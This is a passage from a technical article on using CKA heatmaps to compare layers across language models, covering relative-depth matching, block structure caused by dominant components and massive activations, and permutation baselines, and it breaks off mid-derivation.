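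For most pairs, no scrambled heatmap had a difference as large as the real one. The largest p-value across pairs was 0.00484, and it rose to 0.0154 with blocks of 10 × 10 cells, which preserve more of the original pattern. Claiming that every pair has a diagonal requires rejecting the possibility that any pair lacks one, so the largest p-value is the relevant one. The claim therefore holds at the 5% level with either block size.

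The test doesn't show that individual layers match, though. Suppose two 32-layer models are each split into an early and a late half, and the similarity between layers of the two models is 0.5 within corresponding halves and 0.2 otherwise. The mean is then 0.50 on the diagonal and about 0.35 elsewhere. This heatmap could pass the test even though each layer matches 16 layers in the other model equally well. The curves of best-matching layers are better evidence for a finer correspondence, because two uniform blocks would not produce a steady rise.

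The bootstrap also does not show how much the scores would change with other texts or with newly trained models, because it only rearranges cells of a finished heatmap. The 276 pairs are not independent, since four of the base models appear again in versions trained further to follow instructions. A fine-tuned copy starts from the original model's weights and should match it layer by layer, so the result across companies is more informative.

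### How close is the match to equal relative depth?

In the ice-climbing example, layer 10 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.31 and layer 20 of 42 has a relative depth of 0.48. Matching by relative depth would have paired layer 10 with layer 13 of the 42-layer model. Wolfram and Schein chose these layers as an illustration and do not present them as each other's best match, but their high agreement shows that layers can be similar even when their relative depths differ.

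A simple way to express such a gap is the depth offset. If layer $i$ of model A matches layer $r(i)$ of model B, and the models have $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers, the offset is

$$\delta(i)=\frac{r(i)}{L_B}-\frac{i}{L_A}$$

Equal relative depth means that $\delta(i)=0$. A layer picked at random from B would differ from layer $i$ in relative depth by $\frac{1}{2}\left(x^2+(1-x)^2\right)$ on average, where $x$ is the relative depth of layer $i$. This average is 0.5 at either end of the model and 0.25 in the middle. The offset in the example is 0.16, which is smaller than the 0.29 expected for a random layer, but not by a wide margin.

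The generalised diagonal cannot show how small the offsets are, because its width grows with the difference in depth. For each Llama-3.1-8B layer, it includes 11 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. Layer 10 of Llama can match any of layers 10 to 20 of Gemma, so the example lies at the edge of the band. A match between layers with the same index, which would be expected if absolute depth is what matters, also lies at the edge. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, with 32 and 80 layers, the band includes 49 of the 80 layers, or 61% of the heatmap. For the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B and the 80-layer models, it covers 81%. In such cases the test mainly shows that the early layers of one model do not resemble the late layers of the other.

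The heatmap for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B also departs systematically from proportionality. The early layers match almost one to one, while the middle layers of the larger model are compressed into a few layers of the smaller one. The late layers all resemble one another, so the diagonal fades there. Wolfram and Schein describe this as the typical pattern for models of very different sizes, with little compression in the first 15 to 20 layers.

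The table compares equal relative depth with an idealised version of this description, in which the first 16 layers match one to one and the remaining layers are evenly spaced.

| Layer of Mistral-7B | Match in Llama-3.1-70B at equal relative depth | Match if the first 16 layers pair one to one | Layers inside the generalised diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4–52 |
| 8 | 20 | 8 | 8–56 |
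| 16 | 40 | 16 | 16–64 |
| 24 | 60 | 48 | 24–72 |
| 32 | 80 | 80 | 32–80 |

Both rules lie entirely within the band, so both would pass the test, but they differ by 24 layers at the middle of Mistral-7B. The one-to-one rule gives an offset of −0.30 there, which is further from equal relative depth than a random layer would be on average. Under this rule, each layer of Mistral-7B after layer 16 corresponds to four layers of the larger model. If the early layers match one to one, relative depth is a poor guide for models of such different size, even though the layers keep the same order.

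Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of all sizes need a similar number of layers to parse their input, while the middle layers do more abstract work that a small model can compress or omit. Other evidence doesn't fit a fixed number of early layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) locates a middle stage within each of several models using five diagnostics, including CKA between the model's own layers. It applies CKA to directions that stand for vocabulary items, not to prompts. The middle stage begins around layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and around layer 34 in Llama-3.3-70B, at relative depths of 0.13 and 0.43. Proportional matching would have put the start in the larger model at layer 10, and one-to-one matching at layer 4. These boundaries are rough because they rest on judgements about gradual trends, but the gap is too large for either rule to explain easily.

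A layer in the middle of a model may also match a range of layers, with no clear best one. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compares Llama3-8b's representations of English sentences with DeepSeek-V3's representations of their Hungarian translations, measuring how well one layer's representations predict another's. For a central layer of Llama, the best matches in DeepSeek-V3 span relative depths from roughly 0.45 to 0.8, about a third of the model. Reporting a single best-matching layer in this case would overstate the precision of the match.

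### Diagonals in earlier comparisons

Heatmaps comparing networks of different depth predate the current generation of language models. Wolfram and Schein report that Wu, Belinkov and colleagues saw diagonal structure in some of the comparisons in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020), most notably between BERT-base and BERT-large. These models have 12 and 24 layers but are closely related, so the result is weak evidence about models from different developers. Wu and colleagues also found that early layers were more similar across models than later ones, whereas Wolfram and Schein later reported that similarity was even across layers.

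CKA can show a clear correspondence between layers at very different relative depths, as it has in image networks. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared transformers for images with ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections. The lower half of the ResNet layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer layers. The upper half resembled about the next third. The last third or so of the transformer layers were less similar to every ResNet layer.

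The middle of the ResNet therefore matched a relative depth of about 0.25 in the transformer, and the end of the ResNet matched about 0.58. Raghu and colleagues link the difference in the early layers to attention, which can combine information from the whole image at once. A convolution combines information from only a small neighbourhood, so a ResNet needs many layers to cover the whole image. They think the last part of the transformer has no counterpart in the ResNet because it mainly processes an extra token that collects information for the final classification.

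Matching these two kinds of network by relative depth would have paired the wrong layers almost everywhere. Language models are more alike in design, so matching them by relative depth is more plausible, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

### Does CKA show the diagonal between language models?

Wolfram and Schein claim only that some properties of the activations follow the diagonal pattern, not that nearest neighbours are the correct measure of similarity. They also list earlier comparisons of language models, by Brown, Baek, Lan and their colleagues, in which the chosen measures showed no diagonal. Finding a diagonal with nearest neighbours therefore does not establish that a CKA heatmap would show one.

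Within a single family of models, CKA scores seem to show that corresponding layers lie at the same relative depth. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) compares Llama-2-chat models of different sizes on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The scores are high overall and highest along the main diagonal, with the best matches "almost layer by layer" from shallow to deep. Models in such a family share a vocabulary, a design and much of their training data. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that linear maps trained between the layers of two models in the Qwen family also work best near equal relative depth.

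The results change when the models come from different developers. An informal test of six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters compared four pairs from different developers and one pair from the same family. It used 10,000 prompts and took activations from the residual stream at nine evenly spaced relative depths, which gave 81 cells per pair. The scores are debiased CKA, which averages zero when the two models' prompts are paired at random.

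| Pair | Highest of the 81 scores | Mean of the 81 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.914 | 0.605 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B | 0.181 | 0.052 |

The similarity between families was weak but above chance. In 500 random shufflings of the prompts, neither the highest nor the mean score reached its observed value. The highest scores between families were in the late layers, but scores dropped sharply in the last few. For Gemma and Qwen, the most similar pair was Gemma's layer 18 of 26 and Qwen's layer 23 of 28, an offset of 0.13 in relative depth. This is consistent with a loose correspondence in depth, but the heatmap shows one bright region near the end rather than a diagonal, which would also require early layers to be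 most similar to early layers and middle layers to middle layers.

The two Llama models behaved differently. Their first layers scored 0.914 and their last layers 0.886, perhaps because the models share a vocabulary and have similar input and output weights. The mean over all cells was also high, at 0.605, so even layers at different depths resembled each other. Nine depths per model are too few to detect a shift of less than about an eighth of the model's depth.

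A full layer-by-layer comparison gives a clearer negative result. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) computed linear CKA between every layer of RWKV-4-Raven-7B and every layer of Tulu-Pythia-6.9b. RWKV is a recurrent design that replaces attention with a running state, while Pythia is a transformer. Other conditions favoured a match, since both models have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, their base versions were trained on the same collection of text, and they split text into the same tokens. Because the models are equally deep, layers at the same relative depth have the same index.

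The mean CKA between RWKV and Pythia layers was 0.05 for layers with the same index and 0.03 for all other pairs. Pythia's layer with the same index was the best match for only 2 of RWKV's 32 layers, where guessing would give one on average. The best match was Pythia's first layer for 14 of RWKV's layers and its last layer for another 12. With scores this low, small differences between columns decide the best match, and the average over the diagonal does not show how rarely layers with the same index match best.

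Wolfram and Schein found a diagonal in every pair that included Falcon Mamba, which also lacks ordinary attention. This suggests that the recurrent design does not explain Kotama and colleagues' result. Kotama and colleagues did not rescale the coordinates of the activations, so a few coordinates with large variance could have dominated the score, but they did not test for this.

At the other extreme, Usama and Chang report an average CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in deep layers between 14 models from eight families, measured on 800 reasoning problems. Mixing four benchmarks with different formats may raise such scores but can't fully explain them, because CKA was still between 0.76 and 0.89 on groups of problems from the mathematics benchmark alone. The score was 0.000 at the embedding layer, before the first block. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' different vocabularies.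 It's also possible that all the prompts end in the same token, which would leave no differences between prompts to compare at that layer.

High scores at matched depths show a diagonal only if scores at unmatched depths are lower, and these averages don't compare the two. High scores at the same relative depth can also arise without training. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones.

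Usama and Chang's results also suggest that the last part of a model may have no close counterpart in other models. They trained a simple classifier on each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and split the model at the first layer where this classifier beat chance. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. The 0.274 average is hard to reconcile with 0.917 for deep layers unless the drop is confined to a small part of the network, which fits their description of the transition as narrow. The relative depth of the split also varies between models.

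### Why the comparisons disagree

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) helps explain some of the disagreement, although it did not use CKA. The researchers compared four small transformers from different developers and a Mamba model at relative depths of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. For each model, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each of 160 short texts and computed the distance between every pair of texts. They then measured how well the ranking of these distances agreed between models.

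Agreement was above 0.9 before the first block, which the researchers attribute to words the texts share. It fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle of the networks and recovered to about 0.65 at the final layer. They conclude that in the middle, aligning layer *k* of one model with layer *k* of another is not meaningful.

Wolfram and Schein found no such dip in the middle layers, but they looked at different cells of the heatmap. They reported the score of the best match, wherever it lay, while Gabriel and colleagues compared layers at equal relative depth. If corresponding middle layers lie at different relative depths, as the compressed layers of Llama-3.1-70B suggest, the best match can stay strong while the score at equal relative depth falls. The learned layer maps of Sudakov and colleagues also depart from equal relative depth in the middle, most clearly when the models differ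 in depth. The disagreement may also come from the studies' different measures and different ways of reducing tokens to one vector.

Gabriel and colleagues also found that two directions held 98% to 99.8% of the variance in the middle layers of the four transformers, so linear CKA compares little more than two patterns over the prompts there. If both models have the same two patterns throughout their middle layers, every pair of those layers scores high and the heatmap shows a bright rectangle. If the patterns differ between the models, the scores are low everywhere. A gradual change in the remaining directions would not show up as a diagonal in either case, though it could still change which texts are nearest neighbours. This would account for both the very high and the very low CKA scores between families.

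The comparisons differ in too many ways to confirm this. Kotama and colleagues used a recurrent model, the informal test used small models and only nine depths, and Usama and Chang used exam-like problems instead of web text. A direct check would be to compute CKA on Wolfram and Schein's activations, from the same 24 models and 2,048 texts, and plot the depth offset of the best match under both measures. If the diagonal disappeared under CKA alone, the measure would be responsible, but if it remained, the choice of models and prompts would be the more likely cause of the failures elsewhere.

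## What produces diagonals and blocks in the heatmap?

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a layer's activations contain everything earlier layers added. If every addition changes the similarities between prompts a little, CKA falls gradually with the distance between layers, and the heatmap shows a diagonal. If a few very large components stay the same over many layers, CKA between those layers stays close to 1 whatever else changes, and the heatmap shows a block.

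### Why neighbouring layers are similar

Let $X$ hold the centred activations of one layer, and let $S$ be the sum of the centred outputs of all blocks between this layer and a later one. The later layer's activations are then $X+S$, and its Gram matrix is

$$(X+S)(X+S)^\top=K+E,\qquad E=XS^\top+SX^\top+SS^\top$$

where $K=XX^\top$ as before. CKA is the cosine of the angle between $K$ and $K+E$, so an update that only multiplies $K$ by a constant has no effect. To isolate the part that does, split $E$ into $aK+R$, choosing $a$ so that the entry-by-entry products of $R$ and $K$ add up to zero. With $\varepsilon=\lVert R\rVert_F/\lVert K\rVert_F$, the score is

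$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1+a}{\sqrt{(1+a)^2+\varepsilon^2}}\approx 1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1+a}\right)^2$$

The approximation holds for small $\varepsilon$. If $a=0$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 gives a CKA of 0.995, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 still gives 0.96.

When $S$ is small, the largest terms in $E$ are $XS^\top$ and its transpose, which grow in proportion to $S$. The loss of similarity therefore grows with the square of the update's size relative to the stream, so an update a tenth as large reduces similarity by about a hundredth as much. If the update uses only directions that are empty in $X$, then $XS^\top$ is zero and only $SS^\top$ remains, so the loss is even smaller and grows with the fourth power of the update's relative size. This happens in the earlier four-prompt example, because layer Y is layer X plus a new feature of strength $c$.

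A simple model shows how this plays out over many layers. Suppose the stream starts with one pattern over the prompts, with eigenvalue 1. Each layer then adds a new, unrelated pattern with eigenvalue $v$ in an unused direction. Layers $i$ and $j$, with $i<j$, share the starting pattern and the first $i$ additions, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}(i,j)=\sqrt{\frac{1+iv^2}{1+jv^2}}$$

| Eigenvalue *v* of each addition | Layers 8 and 9 | Layers 8 and 16 | Layers 8 and 32 | Share of layer 32's variance added after layer 8 |
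|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.728 | 0.522 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.965 | 0.905 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 18% |

With large additions, the similarity falls steadily and the heatmap of the model with itself has a clear diagonal. With additions of 0.1, more than half of the variance at layer 32 was added after layer 8, but CKA between the two layers is still above 0.9. This plateau arises even though every layer adds as much as the one before.

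The diagonal also widens with depth, because an addition of the same size changes the residual stream proportionally less when the stream is larger. For $v=1$, layers 24 and 32 have a CKA of 0.87, while layers 8 and 16, which are equally far apart, have a CKA of 0.73.

Real language models show a similar decay. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) computed CKA between the layers of Pythia-6.9B and found that similarity falls gradually as layers get farther apart.

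### Why a diagonal within a model need not appear between models

The residual stream explains why layers change gradually, but not why two models change in the same way. In the simple model, suppose B adds the same patterns as A in the same order, but uses two layers to add each one. Layer 10 of A then matches layer 20 of B. If B is also twice as deep, these layers are at the same relative depth. If B instead adds most of the shared patterns in its first few layers, the heatmap still has a bright line, but the line no longer matches layers at the same relative depth.

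The result is quite different if the models share only the starting pattern and all later additions are unrelated. CKA between layer $i$ of A and layer $j$ of B is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+iv^2)(1+jv^2)}}$$

The CKA score is highest at the smallest $j$ in every row, so every layer of A best matches B's first layer, even though each model on its own has a perfect diagonal. For $v=1$, layer 8 of A scores 0.24 with the first layer of B, 0.11 with layer 8 and 0.06 with layer 32. This may partly explain why Pythia's first layer was the best match for 14 of RWKV's 32 layers in the comparison by Kotama and colleagues.

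### How one shared direction produces a block

Suppose two layers have the same leading pattern over 1,000 prompts, with eigenvalue 10. Each layer also has 100 smaller patterns, each with eigenvalue 0.1, that are unrelated to the other layer's smaller patterns. The total variance of each layer is $10+100\times0.1=20$, so half of it is unrelated to the other layer.

In the eigenvalue form of CKA, the shared pattern contributes $10\times10=100$ to the numerator. The small patterns form 10,000 pairs, each with a weight of $0.1\times0.1$ and a chance squared overlap of about 1/1,000, so together they contribute only about 0.1. Each root in the denominator is $\sqrt{10^2+100\times0.1^2}=\sqrt{101}$. Hence

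$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{100+0.1}{101}\approx0.99$$

Without the leading pattern, the score would be about $0.1/1=0.1$, which is the level that chance alone produces here.

The high score depends on both how much unrelated variance there is and how thinly it is spread. In the next table, the shared pattern always has an eigenvalue of 10, and the eigenvalues of the unrelated patterns always add up to 10.

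| Unrelated patterns in each layer | Eigenvalue of each | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 |

When consecutive layers share the same leading pattern, every pair of them scores about 0.99 and the heatmap shows a bright square, even if the 100 smaller patterns are completely new at each layer. If the leading patterns of two models have a correlation of 0.3, CKA drops to about 0.09 and the corresponding rectangle is dark.

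### Blocks in image networks

Nguyen and colleagues discovered this effect in ResNets trained on small photographs. As the networks became deeper or wider, a large bright square appeared in their heatmaps, mostly in the later layers. The square appeared in every training run, though its size and position varied. It also appeared in networks without residual connections, so a block does not require an additive stream.

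When Nguyen and colleagues kept the design fixed and reduced the training data, narrower networks developed blocks too. They concluded that blocks appear when a network's capacity is large relative to its training data, so absolute size is not the deciding factor.

Three observations linked the blocks to the leading principal component, the pattern over the inputs that explains the most variance in a layer's activations. This component accounted for a large share of the variance in layers inside a block, but not in networks without blocks. A heatmap of the squared cosines between the layers' leading components looked much like the CKA heatmap. Removing the leading component from every layer made the block almost disappear.

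Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much the layers in a block contribute to performance. In networks without a block, the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on successive layers rose steadily, but inside a block it hardly rose. Deleting groups of layers from the middle stage of a network with a block had little effect on the network's accuracy. In a summary for a general audience, they suggest that such layers may refine the representation less efficiently than expected. However, the units in these layers switched on and off about as often as units elsewhere, so each layer still computed a nonlinear transformation of its input.

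In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the leading component to a small group of images. They measured how strongly each test image projected onto it. Most projections were small, but a few were orders of magnitude larger than the median. The images with these large projections, which they call dominant datapoints, also had unusually long activation vectors and looked alike. In one 164-layer network, these images had blue backgrounds, and in a second network of the same design, they had white ones.

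To check that colour was responsible, the researchers made images filled with a single background colour. A solid blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photograph it came from, while a solid white one did not. The second network showed the opposite pattern.

Removing the most dominant 10% of images made the block vanish in all three training runs examined, and in one run removing the top 1% was enough. Only the inputs used to compute CKA had changed, not the networks' weights, so a block depends on both the network and the inputs. Heatmaps of the same networks kept their blocks on slightly corrupted photographs but looked very different on medical images.

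Two training runs each had a block, but the layers in one block were highly dissimilar to those in the other because images of different colours dominated them. Networks without blocks did resemble each other, and Nguyen and colleagues found that their matching layers were at broadly the same proportional depth.

Networks can perform well without blocks. In their 2022 work, Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the leading component accounted for more than 20% of a layer's variance. This removed the block without reducing accuracy. Varying the colours of the training images and starting from a network trained on other data each reduced the block. The researchers caution that their results concern large networks trained on small datasets, and that language models, which are trained on much larger and more varied data, need a separate study.

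### Plateaus inside language models

Heatmaps comparing a language model's layers with each other often have a bright block in the middle and darker edges where the first and last layers are compared with the rest. Ding, Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from an earlier Llama (*A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, 2025). The middle layers formed a block, while the first two layers and the last one were less similar to the rest.

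They used the pattern to shrink the models by merging similar layers. Removing a fifth of Llama-2-7B this way lowered its average score on seven benchmarks from 66.8% to 61.9%. Many middle layers are thus partly redundant, but the five-point loss shows that high similarity does not make them interchangeable.

Brown and colleagues found a similar division in Pythia-6.9B, with the first three layers in one group, the middle layers in another and the final layer on its own. The groups were still visible when they compared this model with smaller Pythia models, and its middle layers were substantially similar to those of the 1-billion and 1.4-billion versions. The blocks in image networks, by contrast, were unique to each training run.

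The 2.8-billion-parameter version was an exception, with middle layers that had low similarity to those of every other Pythia model with at least a billion parameters. Its early group had two layers instead of three, and parts of its design depart from the trend in the rest of the family. A different leading pattern would produce this kind of dark rectangle, but we can't tell from low CKA alone whether the models also differ in their smaller patterns.

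Fine-tuning can produce a different pattern. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang et al., 2021) compared layers of RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, after fine-tuning on twelve language tasks. The heatmaps had one bright square for the earlier layers and another for the later ones, with low similarity between them. Discarding the last few layers didn't hurt performance, even with no further training. As in the image networks, the block corresponded to layers that added little, but only for the task on which the model had been fine-tuned.

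In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) measured CKA between each layer and its neighbours, using last-token activations. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the representation shifted most between layers 8 and 14 and changed little after layer 15. The pattern was similar for all the test sets they tried.

The leading component hardly changed from layer to layer, but the drops in CKA followed changes in the space spanned by the top three components. Across layers, the rank correlation between these drops and changes was 0.86 to 0.95 on four datasets, but only 0.41 on a fifth, where the fourth component also mattered. When the space included the top ten components, its changes no longer resembled the CKA curve. Liu and colleagues conclude that the second and third components account for most of the visible shift. A flat stretch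 in such a curve therefore shows that the top two or three components are stable, while the many weaker ones could still be changing.

### Massive activations

One well-understood cause of dominant components in language models is massive activations, the enormous values that a few coordinates of the residual stream take at a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these activations arise and disappear in Llama and Qwen models.

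In one or two early layers, the feed-forward part amplifies inputs that point in one direction. Its output to the affected coordinates grows with the square of the input's component along that direction. This output stays in the residual stream because the values later blocks add to these coordinates are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

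Sun and colleagues number the attention and feed-forward parts separately. Converted to whole layers, their results for four Qwen models are:

| Model | Number of layers | Massive activations appear at | Later blocks cancel them at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | layers 4 and 5 | layers 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | layer 5 | layers 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | layer 7 | layers 35 and 36 |
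| Qwen3-14B | 40 | layer 7 | layer 40 |

These boundaries fit the common heatmap pattern of a few distinct early layers, a long plateau and a distinct end. Within each generation of Qwen, massive activations appear at nearly the same layer number in the larger and the smaller model, so the start of a block they cause would follow layer number more closely than relative depth.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar explanation in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. In Qwen3-4B, they traced the massive activations to layer 7, where the first token's vector becomes hundreds of times larger. The vector's length and direction then hardly change through the middle layers, and they hardly differ between inputs from different tasks.

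The size of the effect depends on the model's design. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, the largest activation was 3,818 in the standard design and 520 in a version that also rescales the output of every block. The second version predicted text slightly better, so massive activations are not essential to a good language model. A heatmap comparing a model that has them with one that does not could be dark because of that difference alone.

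### Which token positions are affected?

The first token produces massive activations most reliably. Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the start of the input, and in all seven models more than 98% of the items produced massive activations there. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map moves it towards the amplified direction. Delimiters such as periods and newlines can behave similarly because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

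A heatmap computed from many token positions can easily include tokens with massive activations. Suppose one sampled token in 500 has a vector 100 times longer than the others, and all the long vectors point in the same direction. These tokens then carry about 95% of the variance. Any two layers in which the same tokens have these long vectors have a CKA above 0.99, whether or not the layers belong to the same model. Which tokens have massive activations depends largely on position and punctuation, which are the same for different models reading the same text. This probably explains why blocks can be bright in a heatmap comparing two different language models, even though blocks in image networks are unique to each run.

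The choice of tokens may also explain why a few components seem to dominate the variance in some models much more than in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values were only 30 to 40, and hundreds of components were needed to reach the same share. But Sun and colleagues did find massive activations in Llama-3-8B at the first position. Llama's tokenizer normally places a special start token before the text, so the massive activation would fall on that token and not affect the words themselves. Qwen models have no such token, as Shi and colleagues note for Qwen3-4B, so an ordinary word can occupy the first position.

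Last-token heatmaps leave out the first position, so its massive activations cannot dominate them directly. Delimiters still could if only some prompts end in one. If 30 of 1,000 prompts end in a period whose vector is 100 times longer than normal, those 30 account for more than 99% of the variance. They would act like the dominant images, and the heatmap would mainly show whether both models separate them from the other 970. The risk is smaller if every prompt ends in the same delimiter, because the massive vectors are then nearly constant and centring removes their common part.

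Averaging over tokens includes the first position again. If the first token's vector is 1,000 times longer than a typical one, it adds 50 times the typical length to the average of a 20-token prompt, but only 25 times to the average of a 40-token prompt. Because this vector is almost the same in every prompt, the averages then differ mainly by prompt length. Gabriel and colleagues found that two directions held at least 98% of the variance in their averaged activations. This effect could be the reason, although other causes are possible.

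Plateaus can have causes other than massive activations. Liu and colleagues used last tokens and still found little change in the second half of Llama-2-7B-Chat. As the simple model above shows, updates that are small relative to the residual stream are enough to produce a plateau. Any other large component that the later blocks leave in place is also enough.

### What a block does to layer matching

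If two layers of model B are almost identical by CKA, no layer of model A can score very differently with them. Because CKA is a cosine, layer $i$ of A and layers $j$ and $k$ of B satisfy

$$|S_{ij}-S_{ik}|\le\sqrt{2\,(1-\mathrm{CKA}(j,k))}$$

If layers $j$ and $k$ have a CKA of 0.999 with each other, their scores in any row differ by at most 0.045, and at 0.9999 the limit is 0.014. The actual differences are often much smaller, so many cells in a row nearly tie, and a slightly different sample of prompts can move the row's maximum anywhere in the block. In a block of 20 layers, two layers picked independently at random are almost seven layers apart on average.

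The layer with the highest CKA can be a misleading match, as a comparison of two Qwen3 models shows. In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) computed linear CKA between the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, using token positions sampled from 200 texts rather than last tokens. The middle of the heatmap was a block with an average CKA of 0.98 and little contrast. Layer 6 of the larger model was the best match for each of the smaller model's layers 1 to 15, while the smaller model's last four layers matched layers 34 and 35.

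Random variation would have scattered the matches across the block, so something must favour layer 6. Layer 6 is at or next to the layer where Shi and colleagues found that massive activations begin in Qwen3-4B, depending on whether layers are counted from zero or one. The matches probably land there because the shared pattern is purest just after it appears, before later layers have added much else.

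In the 1,000-prompt example, suppose a later layer of B keeps the leading eigenvalue of 10, but the eigenvalues of its 100 unrelated patterns have grown from 0.1 to 0.5. Its CKA with the layer of A falls from 0.99 to 0.89, so the earlier layer of B is the better match. The same would be true for every layer of A with the same leading pattern, and in nearly every resample of the prompts. A best match can therefore be stable without showing which layers correspond in their other features.

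Yang and colleagues then removed the 1% of coordinates with the largest average activations (20 in the smaller model and 25 in the larger one). The best matches moved closer to the diagonal, which is direct evidence that a few coordinates had shaped the original matches. But the correction was incomplete. None of the smaller model's layers matched layers 16 to 26 of the larger model, and the two models' last layers had a CKA of only 0.38.

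One can check the matches in a heatmap with a block by recomputing the heatmap without the leading component, the prompts with the longest centred vectors, or the largest coordinates. If the best matches change greatly, the original ones depended on what was removed. The new matches are not necessarily better, because a dominant component may carry real content. For example, Liu and colleagues link the top components in their models to the step from a chain of reasoning to its conclusion, and a heatmap without those components would omit that step.

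## What would the heatmap show if the prompts were paired at random?

Two layers with nothing in common still have a CKA above zero. The numerator of CKA is a sum of squared covariances, and with a limited number of prompts, some coordinates of one layer always covary with coordinates of the other by chance. Squares are never negative, so these chance covariances add up instead of canceling. The total differs from cell to cell, so a score of 0.3 can be good evidence of similarity in one column of the heatmap and pure chance in another.

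### Shuffling one model's prompts

To measure the chance level, one shuffles the order of model B's prompts, leaves model A's activations unchanged, and recomputes the whole heatmap. The row that holds a question about cooking in A might now hold a statement about football in B. Shuffling removes the pairing between the models but keeps the pattern of similarities within each layer. The procedure is repeated with new random orders, usually several hundred times, and a cell's average score over the shuffles is its random-pairing baseline.

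Each shuffle must use the same prompt order for every layer of B, just as each resampling of prompts must use the same draw for every cell. Separate orders would destroy the dependence between neighbouring layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) includes this rule in a general procedure for any similarity measure, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies it with 500 shuffles per pair of models.

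Shuffling the prompts doesn't require running the models again. It only reorders the rows and columns of B's Gram matrices, which leaves the denominator of CKA unchanged. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. On one older graphics card, 200 shuffles took them 20 milliseconds per pair of layers. At that rate, the 1,344 cells for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would take about 27 seconds.

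The shuffles also give a p-value. If $R$ is the number of shuffles and $r$ of them score at least as high as the real pairing, then

$$p=\frac{1+r}{R+1}$$

The added 1 counts the real pairing as one of the possible orders, so $p$ is never zero. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/501, or about 0.002.

This p-value assumes that every order of the prompts would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Inputs that form a sequence break this assumption. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) compares models of EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, on successive windows of time. It keeps neighbouring windows together by shifting the whole sequence in a circle instead of shuffling the windows freely. Consecutive passages from one document would need similar treatment.

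### How high is the baseline?

For linear CKA, the average over all possible shuffles has an exact formula. It depends on the participation ratio of each layer, an effective number of dimensions:

$$\mathrm{PR}(K)=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the centred Gram matrix $K$. A layer whose variance lies in one direction has a participation ratio of 1, and a layer with equal variance in 50 directions has a ratio of 50. If the variance is unequal across directions, the ratio is smaller than the number of directions. The 1,000-prompt example in the discussion of blocks had one eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred of 0.1, which gives a ratio of only about 4.

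For $n$ prompts, the random-pairing baseline is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(K)\,\mathrm{PR}(L)}}{n-1}$$

*From Plato to Aristotle* proves this for any two layers, and statisticians had already derived it for the RV coefficient. The proof is short. A shuffle moves each diagonal entry of $L$ to another place on the diagonal, so the average diagonal entry is $\mathrm{tr}\,L/n$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}\,L$ is the sum of the diagonal. Centring makes every row of $L$ sum to zero. The off-diagonal entries therefore add up to $-\mathrm{tr}\,L$, and their average is $-\mathrm{tr}\,L/(n(n-1))$. Multiplying these averages by the entries of $K$ and adding up gives

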